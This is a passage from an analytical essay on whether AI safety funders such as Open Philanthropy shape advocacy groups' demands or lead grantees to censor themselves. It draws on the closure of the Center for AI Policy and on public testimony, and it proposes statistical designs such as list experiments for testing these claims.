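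ARI, the group with large Open Philanthropy grants, makes the mildest demand. The channeling hypothesis predicts this, but so does selection, and one group is too few to show a pattern. ARI's low score is also based on a description by the head of the Center for AI Policy, who was competing with ARI for attention and money. He said ARI had made funding for voluntary standards and for a national pool of research computers central to its brand. ARI works on other issues too, and a coder who scored all its public positions might give it a higher score.

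The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) appears in four rows, with demands ranging from security rules for chips to a halt to superintelligence. If every large donor with a fortune from technology pulled grantees toward the same position, the demands of SFF's grantees should be more similar than this. Each grantee might still have softened its demands a little, so the range shows only that groups can take SFF's money and make very different demands.

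FLI supported confrontation with its grant to PauseAI US, which it published on 12 May 2026. The money is for raising public awareness and building community engagement around the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." That message scores 4 for demand. But PauseAI US was asking for a pause long before this grant, so FLI seems to have selected a group that was already confrontational, just as other funders select moderate ones.

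How much the grant could influence PauseAI US depends on what else the group raises. Its dependence on FLI is 0.5 if its total income for the year is $400,000, and 0.2 if its income is $1 million. In either case, the group's boldness is weak evidence of how Coefficient's money would have affected it. According to Holly Elmore, Coefficient turned PauseAI US down, and it may have done so because of tactics the group already used.

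The comparison soon runs into missing data. For example, ControlAI's demand is easy to score because campaigners publicize their demands, but nobody can calculate how much the group depends on a funder without a breakdown of its income.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers and closed two years later for lack of money. It lobbied Congress for a law that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a government office block a system's release if an audit was inadequate. The proposal also included liability rules, monitoring of large data centers, and emergency powers to deal with an AI system escaping human control.

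In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, posted an appeal for donations. He reported that a staff of never more than ten had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, hosted 20 events and made 46 press appearances. Three congressional offices had accepted the center's edits to their draft bills, though none of the bills passed. The center needed at least $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month.

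In 2024, Green-Lowe wrote, several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. It took him about 80 hours to recruit a new employee and about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. In 2025 the center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and several others all declined to support it. Some funders told him that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others preferred different projects, or had heard from third parties that the center was not worth funding.

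One reader of the appeal raised the common suspicion about funders' ties to AI companies, but was not confident that those ties explained the center's trouble. The reader also credited Jaan Tallinn, himself an investor in Anthropic, with supporting the center.

The refusals don't fit that suspicion very well. MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, so it is unlikely to have rejected the center for being too hard on AI companies. According to Green-Lowe, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had nearly the opposite complaint. The manager thought the center was blurring the danger of human extinction with ordinary worries about unreliable software, and feared it would give up a clear message to gain influence. If the center had changed its language to please him, its score for language would have gone up.

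In its rejection letter, which Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy praised the center's thinking on policy but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes" and its record as a lobbyist. It also said it had an "especially high bar" for advocacy groups of this legal type because of "heightened sensitivities" and less favorable tax treatment. "Heightened sensitivities" could refer to a general fear of political controversy, which would disadvantage confrontational groups, or only to the extra care that lobbying grants need. The letter contained no scores, so an outsider can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

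The refusals were probably not independent of one another either. One SFF Recommender told the center that they were not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. If several funders consulted the same few people, a handful of negative opinions could have caused most of the refusals.

Other research suggests that grantmaking decisions often depend on who else gives and receives. *Networks, Uncertainty Reduction and Strategic Decision-making in Social Movement Fields* (Simpson, 2016) analyzed 3,261 grants from 136 foundations to 66 groups opposed to the idea that humans are changing the climate. It treated the grants as links in a network and found that high-status foundations tended to prefer low-status groups. Simpson's explanation is that foundations wanted innovation, whereas well-funded groups may avoid changing course for fear of alienating existing supporters.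 A study that treated every grant decision as a separate event would miss this dependence. For the same reason, it would be wrong to treat the center's rejections as eight or more separate judgments of its tactics.

### What the center's staff got wrong, and what they softened

A former research fellow at the center said it closed partly because of its own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, which left people in jobs that didn't suit them and the organization short of technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The fellow had first thought that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but after speaking with people who knew them, he decided that the center's failings had mattered more than he had believed. He still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high, and nobody he talked to had argued that the center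 did more harm than good.

Green-Lowe's appeal supports part of this account. He wrote that most of the original volunteers quit soon after the first professional hires, that he had been doing several jobs at once, and that an experiment with lower salaries had attracted candidates with serious problems. Even a funder indifferent to tactics could have had doubts about such an organization. But young organizations often have such difficulties, and donors had given generously in 2024, when the center was less experienced.

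The center did moderate its demands. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it. But when he and his colleagues raised a ban or a pause with congressional staff, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. When they talked about mandatory audits, they were invited back. By his account, the center moderated its demands in response to congressional staff, and a group with the same audience and a different funder might have made the same choice.

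The center also revised its model law in April 2025, while its money was running out, to rely more on private auditors and less on government bureaucracy. Green-Lowe said the center wanted a proposal friendlier to Republicans, who by then controlled both Congress and the White House. A researcher who had only the dates might instead suspect that the center was trying to win back donors. Green-Lowe's explanation is plausible because replacing bureaucrats with auditors is a natural concession to Republicans, but it would do little for a donor who disliked binding rules, since audits remained mandatory.

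The closure therefore offers little evidence of transformation and better evidence of field-shaping. Of the three groups in the table that mainly lobby, two asked for binding rules before the center closed, and one of the remaining two does now. Neither remaining group had to change its position for this to happen. The former fellow knew of no other advocacy group still developing such an ambitious law. Someone who studied only the groups that existed in 2026 would miss these changes.

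### Advocacy's share of the money

Former staff of the center also argued that it was hurt by a wider imbalance between research and advocacy. The research fellow claimed that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, and Green-Lowe claimed there are three researchers for every advocate. Both figures would be useful in a study of field-shaping, but they are much less certain than they sound.

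The fellow read through publicly listed grants and, without doing a full calculation, judged that less than 2 percent of the money went to direct advocacy. By this he meant work like that of 501(c)(4) organizations, a type of American nonprofit that can lobby far more than a charity can. The true share was probably higher, he thought, because some funders don't publish their political grants and because he had left out individual donors. He was 90 percent confident that it was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the field's funding guessed 2.5 percent, and the fellow applied that to a total of $800 million a year:

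0.025 × $800 million = $20 million

He thought the total could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. The plausible amounts therefore range from $4 million (1 percent of the lower total) to $300 million (15 percent of the higher), a factor of 75. The five largest funders gave about $525 million combined in 2025. If that was the total, 2.5 percent would be about $13 million.

This estimate also doesn't cover all outside tactics. It includes a lobbyist's quiet meeting with a senator's aide but may leave out a charity's media campaign. An estimate based on grants can miss campaigns that FLI runs with its own money.

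Green-Lowe counted the staff of American organizations, using their websites and LinkedIn, and sorted them by job title. He classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the overview of his series of posts, gives the rounder figure of three.

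Several of his choices could change the ratio. He left out his ten colleagues because he expected them to lose their jobs. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio would be 3.1. He also calculated that if researchers spent a tenth of their time promoting their findings, and this was half as effective as full-time advocacy, there would be about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, a ratio of 2.8. Including British organizations such as GovAI, which he excluded, could raise the ratio, because they have many researchers whose work is relevant to American policy. The former fellow believed the true ratio was closer to five.

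Job titles are an imperfect guide to what people do. A policy analyst who drafts a bill for a lobbyist to take to Congress does quite different work from one who writes about the distant future of AI, but both count as researchers here. Green-Lowe didn't publish his list of names, though he offered to share it privately with people with a legitimate reason to see it. He explained that some organizations try hard to look like mainstream think tanks and that others want to avoid controversy. If he is right, part of the field has adopted milder public language for reasons that may have nothing to do with donors.

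Researchers clearly outnumber advocates, since none of these adjustments comes close to reversing the ratio. The cause of the imbalance is less certain. Gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations aren't tax-deductible in the United States, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't make them. The former fellow estimated that this makes about 38 percent of American giving unavailable to these organizations. Tax law could therefore produce an imbalance even if every donor favored confrontational tactics.

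Donors may also have contributed without meaning to. The former fellow counted more than ten fellowships that train AI safety researchers and none that trains people to go directly into advocacy. Green-Lowe found about four people with research backgrounds for every political advocate on the funders' own grantmaking teams, and he suspected that grantmakers are most comfortable with the kind of work they know. If he is right, grantmakers shaped the field by favoring familiar work, without intending to protect anyone. To measure this effect, a researcher would have to estimate how many advocates there would be without the large donors. There might be fewer than there are now, because some of those donors also fund advocacy.

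### The lobbyists Open Philanthropy chose

Open Philanthropy supported lobbying. On its recommendation, Good Ventures gave a significant amount to the 501(c)(4) side of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A former colleague of Green-Lowe's reported that Open Philanthropy also made large grants to ARI's charitable side. When he checked Open Philanthropy's public list of grants in 2025, he found no other 501(c)(4) grant.

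ARI wants to be the place people in Washington go for advice on any AI issue. It works on present harms as well as catastrophic risks, and the former fellow said it had the biggest team in the field and a lot of traditional policy experience. Like ARI, the Center for AI Policy was in Washington, could lobby freely and worked on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy funded one and rejected the other, so the pair is about as close to a controlled comparison as the field currently offers.

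Unfortunately, the two groups differed in more than one respect:

| | Milder demands | Stronger demands |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy had confidence in its lobbying | ARI: funded | No known case |
| Open Philanthropy doubted its lobbying | No known case | Center for AI Policy: rejected |

Open Philanthropy would fund the skilled groups in the top row if it cared only about skill, and the groups with mild demands in the left column if it cared only about mild demands. Both rules give the same result for the two groups whose cases are known. They would give different results for a skilled lobbying group that wanted mandatory audits, so whether Open Philanthropy funded such a group would help show which rule it followed, provided that someone other than the funder judged the group's skill. Otherwise a grantmaker who disliked the group's demands might sincerely see them as a sign of poor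 political judgment.

Even a clear answer would show only how Open Philanthropy selected its grantees. To learn whether Open Philanthropy changed ARI, a researcher would need to know what ARI's founders proposed before they sought its money. The researcher would also need to know how demands developed among lobbyists who made similar early proposals but never sought a grant from Open Philanthropy.

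### Applicants just above and just below a cutoff

The best feasible comparison would use applicants who barely won a grant and applicants who barely missed one. Suppose a funder scores every application and pays for those above a fixed threshold. Applicants far above it will differ in many ways from applicants far below it, but those a tenth of a point on either side should be much alike. Which of them gets the money is then almost a matter of luck. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity design*, because they look for a sudden jump in the outcome at the cutoff:

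*effect near the cutoff = average outcome just above − average outcome just below*

Generally, one manager of the Long-Term Future Fund investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, other managers may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold. The threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for some years and later rose to 2.9.

Imagine that a year after the decision, outside tactics make up 24 percent of the public acts of groups just above 2.9 and 30 percent of the acts of groups just below it. The difference is −6 points. This understates the effect if some groups above the line never got their money and some below it found a similar grant elsewhere. If 90 percent of the first set and 30 percent of the second ended up with such a grant, the effect of having one is

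(24 − 30) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = −10 points

This calculation assumes that landing above or below the line affects tactics only through the money. It also treats similar grants from different funders as interchangeable. To measure one funder's influence, a researcher would need to know where each rejected group's replacement money came from and how those donors affect tactics.

A study like this needs many applicants near the funding cutoff. If the share of outside tactics varies between groups with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a researcher needs about 98 groups on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. If the researcher can also adjust for each group's tactics before it applied, and earlier and later tactics have a correlation of 0.8, the requirement drops to about 35 on each side. A single round of grants to AI advocacy groups is unlikely to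 provide even that many, so researchers would have to pool data from several years or several funders.

They would also need data that funders rarely release:

- the score of every applicant, including those rejected, as it stood before the decision
- the threshold in each round, and any exceptions to it
- each applicant's public acts before it applied and for at least a year afterward
- all the large grants that each applicant received from other funders
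- the date and cause of any closure

If grantmakers raise the scores of groups they like, say from 2.8 to 3.0, the groups just above the funding threshold will no longer resemble those just below it. An unusual number of scores just above the threshold would be a sign of this, as would a difference in how the two sets of groups behaved before they applied.

Closures are a more serious difficulty. Suppose 20 groups narrowly miss a grant and five of them close. The 15 survivors devote an average of 30 percent of their acts to outside tactics. If the other five would have used no outside tactics, the average for all 20 would be 22.5 percent. If they would have used only outside tactics, it would be 47.5 percent. The figure for funded groups is 24 percent, so the simple difference at the cutoff, funded minus unfunded, could be anywhere from +1.5 to −23.5 points. Researchers should therefore report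 closures as a separate outcome and score the tactics each closed group used in its last months.

Like other comparisons with rejected applicants, this one can't detect moderation in anticipation of funding. The result also applies only to borderline applicants. An organization that a funder was certain to support might respond to the money quite differently.

The funders who matter most would have to change how they keep records before anyone could try this. The Long-Term Future Fund has scores, but it makes small grants, mainly for research and training, and apparently none to 501(c)(4) groups. The numbers from SFF's Recommenders help determine both whether a group gets money and how much, so there is no single cutoff. Open Philanthropy said it judged AI governance applications "holistically" against several published criteria, and the Center for AI Policy never received a score. Green-Lowe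 has urged funders to adopt written scoring rubrics so that applicants know what to aim for. If Coefficient's grantmakers recorded a score for every advocacy group before each decision and kept the scores of those they rejected, those records would also provide the data for this test.

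## What grantees and rejected applicants say about self-censorship

Funders keep most of their records private, but some applicants have publicly described their experience. Their testimony could reveal things that no comparison of groups can, such as an essay that someone decided not to publish. But people tend to treat "I was refused," "I kept quiet" and "others keep quiet" as the same claim.

Rejected applicants know that a funder refused them, but they usually have to guess why. People who kept quiet know what they held back and have at least a good idea of why. People who say that others keep quiet are passing on private conversations or guessing. The most useful evidence for testing self-censorship would be first-person accounts from people who kept quiet, but almost nobody has given one publicly.

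### Habryka's warning about Good Ventures

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong through his organization Lightcone Infrastructure, has made the most specific claim about how criticizing a funder affects the chance of getting a grant. Replying to Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) on 14 November 2024, he agreed that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with its critics. But his "honest best guess" was that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could "very much influence" whether a grant went through. He thought criticizing Open Philanthropy would also hurt, but much less. He added that people needed to know this when deciding how open to be about their opinions.

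A grantee who believes this warning may keep quiet even if the warning is wrong. Habryka did not name an applicant who had lost a grant for criticizing Moskovitz, and he presented the claim as a guess.

Habryka described being refused funding in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, a 2024 forum post announcing that the foundation would leave several areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. He had asked Open Philanthropy to support Lightspeed Grants, a platform he was building so that more donors could fund the field. After six months of delays, he wrote, it unexpectedly told him that it would fund nothing at Lightcone except LessWrong. He had also gathered, from conversations with staff and people close to them, that the staff considered his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) a waste of time.

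Another commenter thought it was natural for Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind SFF, to pay for such projects. Habryka agreed that this was "not a crazy decision" but said the discouragement had done more damage than the missing money. If he is right, Open Philanthropy made its grantees more dependent on it by weakening their alternatives, even if it had no view on what they said in public.

Habryka also has an interest in the outcome. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen describes Habryka's plans for a better version of the S-Process, the method SFF uses to divide its money. Such a platform would benefit if donors and applicants lost confidence in the field's largest grantmaker. But Habryka may also want to build an alternative because of what he saw as a grantee, so his interest is a reason to check his claims rather than dismiss them.

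He returned to the subject in April 2025 on a podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). According to the hosts' summary, his main claim was that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In this account, projects had to be *obviously* low-risk because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. This claim is about which projects got money, and is easier to support than the claim that critics lose grants. The hosts said they regretted that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

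A listener commenting under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* objected that "reputation" was too simple, and quoted comments in which Moskovitz had called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and listed other scarce resources, including energy, attention and political influence. Habryka thought Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline and objected only to particular misreadings. The difference matters less for a grantee than for Moskovitz's good name. If controversy takes up hours of the donor's attention, a grantee who hopes for renewal has a reason to avoid it, even if the donor never wants to punish anyone.

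In the 2024 thread, Moskovitz came close to conceding part of the point when he told Habryka that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions." He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. He has since deleted his account, so the comment is now anonymous, but its context makes the author clear. However, he was talking about Open Philanthropy's staff, not its grantees, and he said he was relying on Habryka's reading of how the staff felt because he didn't work from their office. His comment therefore can't independently confirm what Habryka says.

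In another comment, which he labeled speculative, Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy would never openly tell grantees to avoid controversy, but would give less money to those who didn't take the hint. If he is right, the claim is harder to test, because a lack of explicit instructions is consistent with both quiet pressure and no pressure. Some of the pressure he described may have eased. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was now willing to consider work on the moral status of digital minds and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy.

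### Elmore's refusal

Holly Elmore, a rejected applicant, wrote in a fundraising appeal, probably from late 2024, that "Open Phil will not fund us for political reasons" and that PauseAI US had no big funders. She knows that Open Philanthropy didn't fund her, but "political reasons" is her account of its motive. The phrase could mean a dislike of protest, a fear of controversy, sympathy for Anthropic or the ordinary difficulty of funding political work. In the same appeal, she described PauseAI US as a political organization that many charitable funders exclude.

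Elmore was more definite later, after someone on the forum took PauseAI US's "fundraising challenges" as a sign that major funders weren't excited about it. She replied that the group had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and SFF, and that Open Philanthropy had given her "the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win. She thought her group's finances were probably healthier than those of charities that got all their money from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. The other person withdrew the remark and pointed out that a funder might refuse a project because it strongly opposes it, because the project falls just below its bar, or for some reason in between.

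"No big funders" and "many funders" can both be true, especially at different times. But a director has a reason to stress need when asking for donations and to stress support when the group has just been called unpopular, so a researcher should take the group's income from its accounts.

Elmore's case is poor evidence of self-censorship because she hasn't censored herself. In her appeal, she even presented independence from Open Philanthropy and the AI companies as a reason to donate. A group has very little to lose by criticizing a funder that has permanently refused it. The refusal might still have frightened other founders into planning something quieter than a protest, but only those founders could confirm that.

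Elmore and Habryka are also not entirely independent sources. Before she set up PauseAI US, Elmore received a grant from Lightspeed, a program Habryka created. Nothing suggests that they coordinated their complaints, but people who share a funder and a forum have likely heard each other's explanations.

### Grantees who speak freely

Some people say they have felt no need to hold back. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures*, writing "from a grantee pov", reported hearing a lot of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise, and spending "considerable energy" criticizing it. This is close to the evidence a skeptic of Habryka's claim would want. It would be more useful with a name and the dates of any grants, because a researcher could then check whether the money continued after the criticism.

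Other testimony concerns social pressure, which can silence people even when funding is not at stake. After Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about who softens their language and why, a commenter called titotal claimed that the pressure in effective altruism falls mostly on skeptics. Titotal suspected that people who privately think the danger is nonsense say something diplomatic instead. David Mathers replied that both groups could be toning down their views, skeptics inside the movement and believers outside it.

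Matthew Barnett, who describes himself as leaning toward skepticism, then reported that he didn't feel this pressure, at least not strongly, though people had largely ignored his arguments. Linch, another commenter, doubted that Barnett was a good example because his risk estimates seemed close to the median. Barnett replied that his values still differed sharply from the usual ones, since he would accept some added risk for faster progress.

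Barnett, one of the few people present who could speak from experience, denied titotal's claim about other people, but Barnett can't speak for anyone who stayed out of the conversation. The exchange also shows that self-censorship can mean exaggerating warnings as well as softening them. A survey with questions only about softening would miss anyone who had exaggerated.

### Muehlhauser's reply

On 14 November 2024, Muehlhauser responded to the critics in the lukeprog thread, writing that most of the guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy declined something were wrong. He said the staff often thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, or had other priorities that quarter. He considered it "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and said it had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work, including some who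 doubted that AI posed a global catastrophic risk. He added that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies in official communications, and he thought such criticism was too rare.

He knows more about these decisions than any applicant does, because he took part in many of them. But he has an obvious interest in defending his employer, and he probably hears little about self-censorship, since a grantee who is afraid of offending a funder is unlikely to confide in its staff.

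A reader asked for examples of the official criticism. On 3 January 2025 Muehlhauser posted a sample of 32 links that a colleague had collected. The next day Habryka questioned two of the names. One was Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Habryka didn't think Open Philanthropy had ever funded Future Perfect. Muehlhauser's colleague checked again and confirmed this, so Muehlhauser withdrew Piper and another Future Perfect writer, Sigal Samuel. He replaced them with a similar post by a grantee, Matt Reardon.

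Habryka also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Muehlhauser kept him on the list because Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and would consider funding it again. Habryka accepted this, recalling a grant in 2022, but said that ARC had also avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. Someone whose employer has stopped taking a funder's money can speak more freely than someone waiting for a renewal, so a past grant is weaker evidence than a current one. The list would be more informative if it gave the date of each grant beside each criticism.

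Thirty links remained after the corrections. Twenty-seven lead to posts on X from 16 accounts, one of which posted six. The other three lead to a forum post about Anthropic's research, an open letter that several grantees signed, and a report card on AI companies' safety, with several grantees among the graders. Most of the links show individuals speaking for themselves, whereas Muehlhauser had said that grantees criticized companies in official communications. A director who criticizes a company sharply on a personal account may still approve a much gentler press release.

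The list shows that grantees can criticize AI companies in public, which Habryka had hardly denied. He had written that Open Philanthropy was "pretty OK" with criticism of OpenAI and that criticizing Anthropic was "slightly risky", depending on how one did it. A funder who worries about AI may well welcome such criticism. Habryka's stronger warning concerned criticism of Good Ventures and Moskovitz, and grantees' criticism of AI companies, however frequent, does not show what happens to a grantee who criticizes Moskovitz.

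Grantees' disagreement with a donor's premises doesn't settle the matter either, because a grantee who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible can say so politely in a paper without embarrassing the donor. A better answer to Habryka would be a list of grantees who criticized Good Ventures or Moskovitz by name, showing who later had their grants renewed and who lost them. Coefficient Giving could compile most of this list from its own records.

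Moskovitz's conduct in the 2024 thread is some evidence that he is not vindictive toward critics. He replied to Habryka at length, said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged Habryka from seeking other funders, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. But he also said that he withheld details of his decisions because people used them to attack him. Without those details, applicants have to guess at his reasons, and some will guess that they were punished for speaking.

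### Why the loudest witnesses mislead

People who fear a funder most have the strongest reason not to say so. Suppose 20 of 100 grantees censor themselves. If one of them admits it publicly and 20 of the other 80 say publicly that they speak freely, only one of the 21 statements will report self-censorship. A reader who relies on those statements will estimate the rate at about 5 percent instead of 20 percent.

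Rejected applicants tend to err in the opposite direction, overstating the funder's influence. They have less to lose by complaining, and most people would rather believe a funder rejected them for being too bold than for seeming incompetent. But they may be right. An applicant with a weak plan and an offensive opinion can lose a grant because of either, and can't tell which from a one-line rejection.

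Groups that have closed often say nothing. The Center for AI Policy left a detailed account of its last months, but a project that ran out of money after half a year may leave only a defunct website. Someone who decided not to start a protest group after reading a funder's priorities won't appear on any list of applicants.

Stories also change as people pass them on. One forum user posted an account of how Open Philanthropy had treated an anonymous applicant, then learned they had misunderstood the order of events. The user apologized and wrote that there had been "no broken promises". They said they had been too quick partly because they already worried about having a single dominant donor. Someone who expects a funder to behave badly can easily hear an ambiguous story as damning, and a reader who never saw the correction would have counted the original post as evidence.

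People can also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to their own grants. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The speakers took seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon, but they insisted on confidentiality. According to the commenter, they feared that others would conclude AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. An interviewer who asked only "Have you ever kept quiet about AI risk?" could not distinguish this strategic silence from that of a grantee protecting a salary.

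### What activists told the US Institute of Peace

*Donor Assistance in the Transparency and Accountability Movement* (O'Regan 2019) is a more systematic attempt to ask activists about donors. It covers anti-corruption groups, many of them dependent on foreign money, in Kenya, Nigeria and Ukraine. O'Regan's team at the US Institute of Peace held a two-day workshop in each country and conducted more than 70 interviews in 2017 and 2018. They spoke to activists with and without foreign funding, officials the activists had targeted, and local observers such as journalists. They also asked the activists how their work would have differed without the money, which is the question a test of channeling needs to answer.

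Nearly all the activists said that foreign funders influenced their goals and activities. "Whoever funds you, you work per their booklet," one Kenyan told the interviewers. Others complained less about funders' orders than about grant proposals, which committed them in advance to a fixed series of activities. Groups with foreign funding also said they were uncomfortable with protest and more comfortable with media campaigns or direct talks with officials. These complaints about foreign donors are more believable because the activists made them in a study supported by one, the American government agency USAID.

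In a written questionnaire, however, O'Regan's participants tended to agree that foreign support matched their organizations' goals. He also analyzed a 2017 survey in which Rhize, an organization that supports social movements, questioned more than 1,100 activists in ten countries. Activists who got most of their budget from abroad chose much the same issues as those who got no foreign funding, and were only negligibly less likely to list nonviolent direct action, such as protest, among their tactics.

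Perhaps people overstate a donor's influence when an interviewer asks them about it. The survey may also have missed that influence because it recorded which tactics an activist used but not how well or how forcefully, so it would count a small, polite rally and a long blockade equally. Some groups had also learned to seek out donors who already shared their plans. This is a form of selection, and these groups could honestly report both that donors restrict people and that their own donor suited them.

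Money also changed tactics by making expensive ones possible. A Ukrainian activist without foreign funding said that his group mostly picketed and had considered going to court but couldn't afford the lawyers and fees. With a grant, it might have switched from picketing to lawsuits. A researcher would have recorded that as moderation, even if no donor had asked for the change and the activist had already wanted it.

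The team had trouble finding anyone to compare the funded groups with. At one workshop, none of the 14 participants could name a group or activist that used no foreign money. Of the 85 people who completed the questionnaire, 68 percent worked for organizations that got more than half of their funding from abroad. O'Regan warned that groups without foreign money might have differed from the funded ones to begin with, and that his method was "akin to a self-evaluation". Finding a comparison group would also be hard in a study of AI safety, and harder for technical research than for advocacy, where PauseAI US and a few others can describe working without the largest funder's money.

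Interviewers could improve on this method by asking about particular events. "Tell me about the last public statement that you or a colleague changed or dropped" is a better prompt than "Does your funder limit you?", which invites an opinion. They could then ask who suggested the change, when, and why, and should let people give their own reasons before mentioning money. Later, they could ask what the group would do next month if the same budget came from thousands of strangers. This changes the donor but not the amount of money, so interviewers wouldn't mistake the Ukrainian's shortage of lawyers for fear of a funder.

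### A list experiment

Even good questions won't help if people are afraid to answer them. An anonymous survey offers less protection than it seems to, as someone who had worked as a funder observed, because a person with a specific criticism can't say much without revealing which grant it concerns. A *list experiment* avoids this by never asking anyone to admit to anything in particular. It works like this:

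1. The researcher writes four harmless statements, such as "I have spoken at a conference this year" and "I have changed jobs this year."
2. A computer randomly divides the respondents into two halves. One half sees these four statements. The other half sees the same four and a sensitive one: "In the past year I held back a public criticism because it might have cost my organization funding."
3. Everyone reports how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.
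4. The researcher subtracts the average for the short list from the average for the long list.

Suppose people with the short list report an average of 1.9 true statements and people with the long list report 2.1. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the extra 0.2 comes from the sensitive statement, and about 20 percent of respondents have censored themselves. A person who answers "3" doesn't reveal whether they are among them, because any three of the statements could be true.

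The protection fails for anyone who answers "5", since that reveals that every statement is true of them. The researcher should therefore include at least one harmless statement that is true of almost nobody and one that is true of almost everybody. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that seeing the sensitive statement doesn't change how they answer the others.

Its main drawback is the number of people it needs. The harmless statements add random variation, which can drown out the difference between the halves. If the number of true statements has a standard deviation of 1, the number of people required in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting a prevalence of 20 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, is

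2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 390

or about 780 people in total. By Jason Green-Lowe's count, American AI governance organizations had the equivalent of about 258 full-time researchers and advocates in 2025. The experiment would need three times as many people as that whole field employed. If all 258 took part, it could reliably detect self-censorship only if about 35 percent of them practiced it. An estimate of 20 percent would have a margin of error running from below zero to 44 percent.

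A careful design can reduce the requirement. The researcher can pick harmless statements that make most people's totals similar, for example by pairing statements that are rarely both true of the same person. Another option is to give everyone two different lists and add the sensitive statement to the first list for half of the people and to the second list for the other half. Everyone then helps to measure it. If people with high totals on one list tend to have high totals on the other, the two-list version gains further precision:

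| Design | People in each half | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One list, standard deviation of 1 | 390 | 780 |
| One list, standard deviation of 0.6 | 140 | 280 |
| Two lists, unrelated totals | 196 | 392 |
| Two lists, totals with a correlation of 0.5 | 98 | 196 |

The last design could work in American AI governance if three-quarters of the people in the field responded, which is a lot to expect of a survey about their employers' donors. Adding technical researchers and people in other countries would enlarge the pool, but many of them never have to decide whether to criticize a funder in public, so their answers would lower the average and make self-censorship harder to detect.

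It would be much harder to show that one funder's grantees censor themselves more than other people do. With a single list and a standard deviation of 1, detecting a 20-percentage-point difference between two groups of equal size would take more than 3,000 respondents. A list experiment could therefore roughly estimate how common self-censorship is, but it probably couldn't identify which donor is responsible.

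Researchers can then ask the people who saw only the short list the sensitive question directly. If 5 percent of them admit to holding back but the estimate from the list experiment is 20 percent, most people who held back probably don't admit it in ordinary surveys, out of fear or embarrassment. If the two figures match, researchers can use direct questions, which require far fewer respondents.

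### Drafts and published versions

Documents can reveal self-censorship that people have forgotten or would rather not admit. Many organizations write in shared files that save every version and comment, so a researcher could compare a private draft with what the group published. One critic of Open Philanthropy described a culture around it in which people check with one another before saying or doing anything controversial. If so, the comments on those drafts should include some of that checking.

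Coders could score the draft and the final text on the scales for demand and language without knowing which was which. A fall from 4 to 3 would show that the text had become milder but not why, because editors also remove claims that are false, libelous or too long. To find out why, the researcher would need to read the comments and ask the writer about each important change soon after it was made.

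Comparing drafts about different targets would help separate a funder's influence from ordinary editing. Suppose a researcher collects 20 drafts that criticize a group's main funder or a company with close ties to that funder, and 20 that criticize a company without such ties. If the groups softened 12 of the first 20 (60 percent) and 7 of the second 20 (35 percent), the 25-point gap would be suggestive, but with so few drafts it could easily be due to chance. The gap might also have nothing to do with the funder if writers know less about one company and make more mistakes about it.

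Few groups will give outside researchers unpublished drafts that criticize a donor. More might take part if an independent archive held the files and released only the scores and dates, but the groups with the most to hide would still be the most likely to refuse. Drafts also can't capture criticism that nobody wrote down, so a group that censors itself thoroughly could have drafts as mild as its published statements. Interviewers could look for this by asking staff each month which statements or protests they had considered and dropped, before they forget the idea or find a better-sounding reason for dropping it.

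## Whether advocacy follows changes in funding

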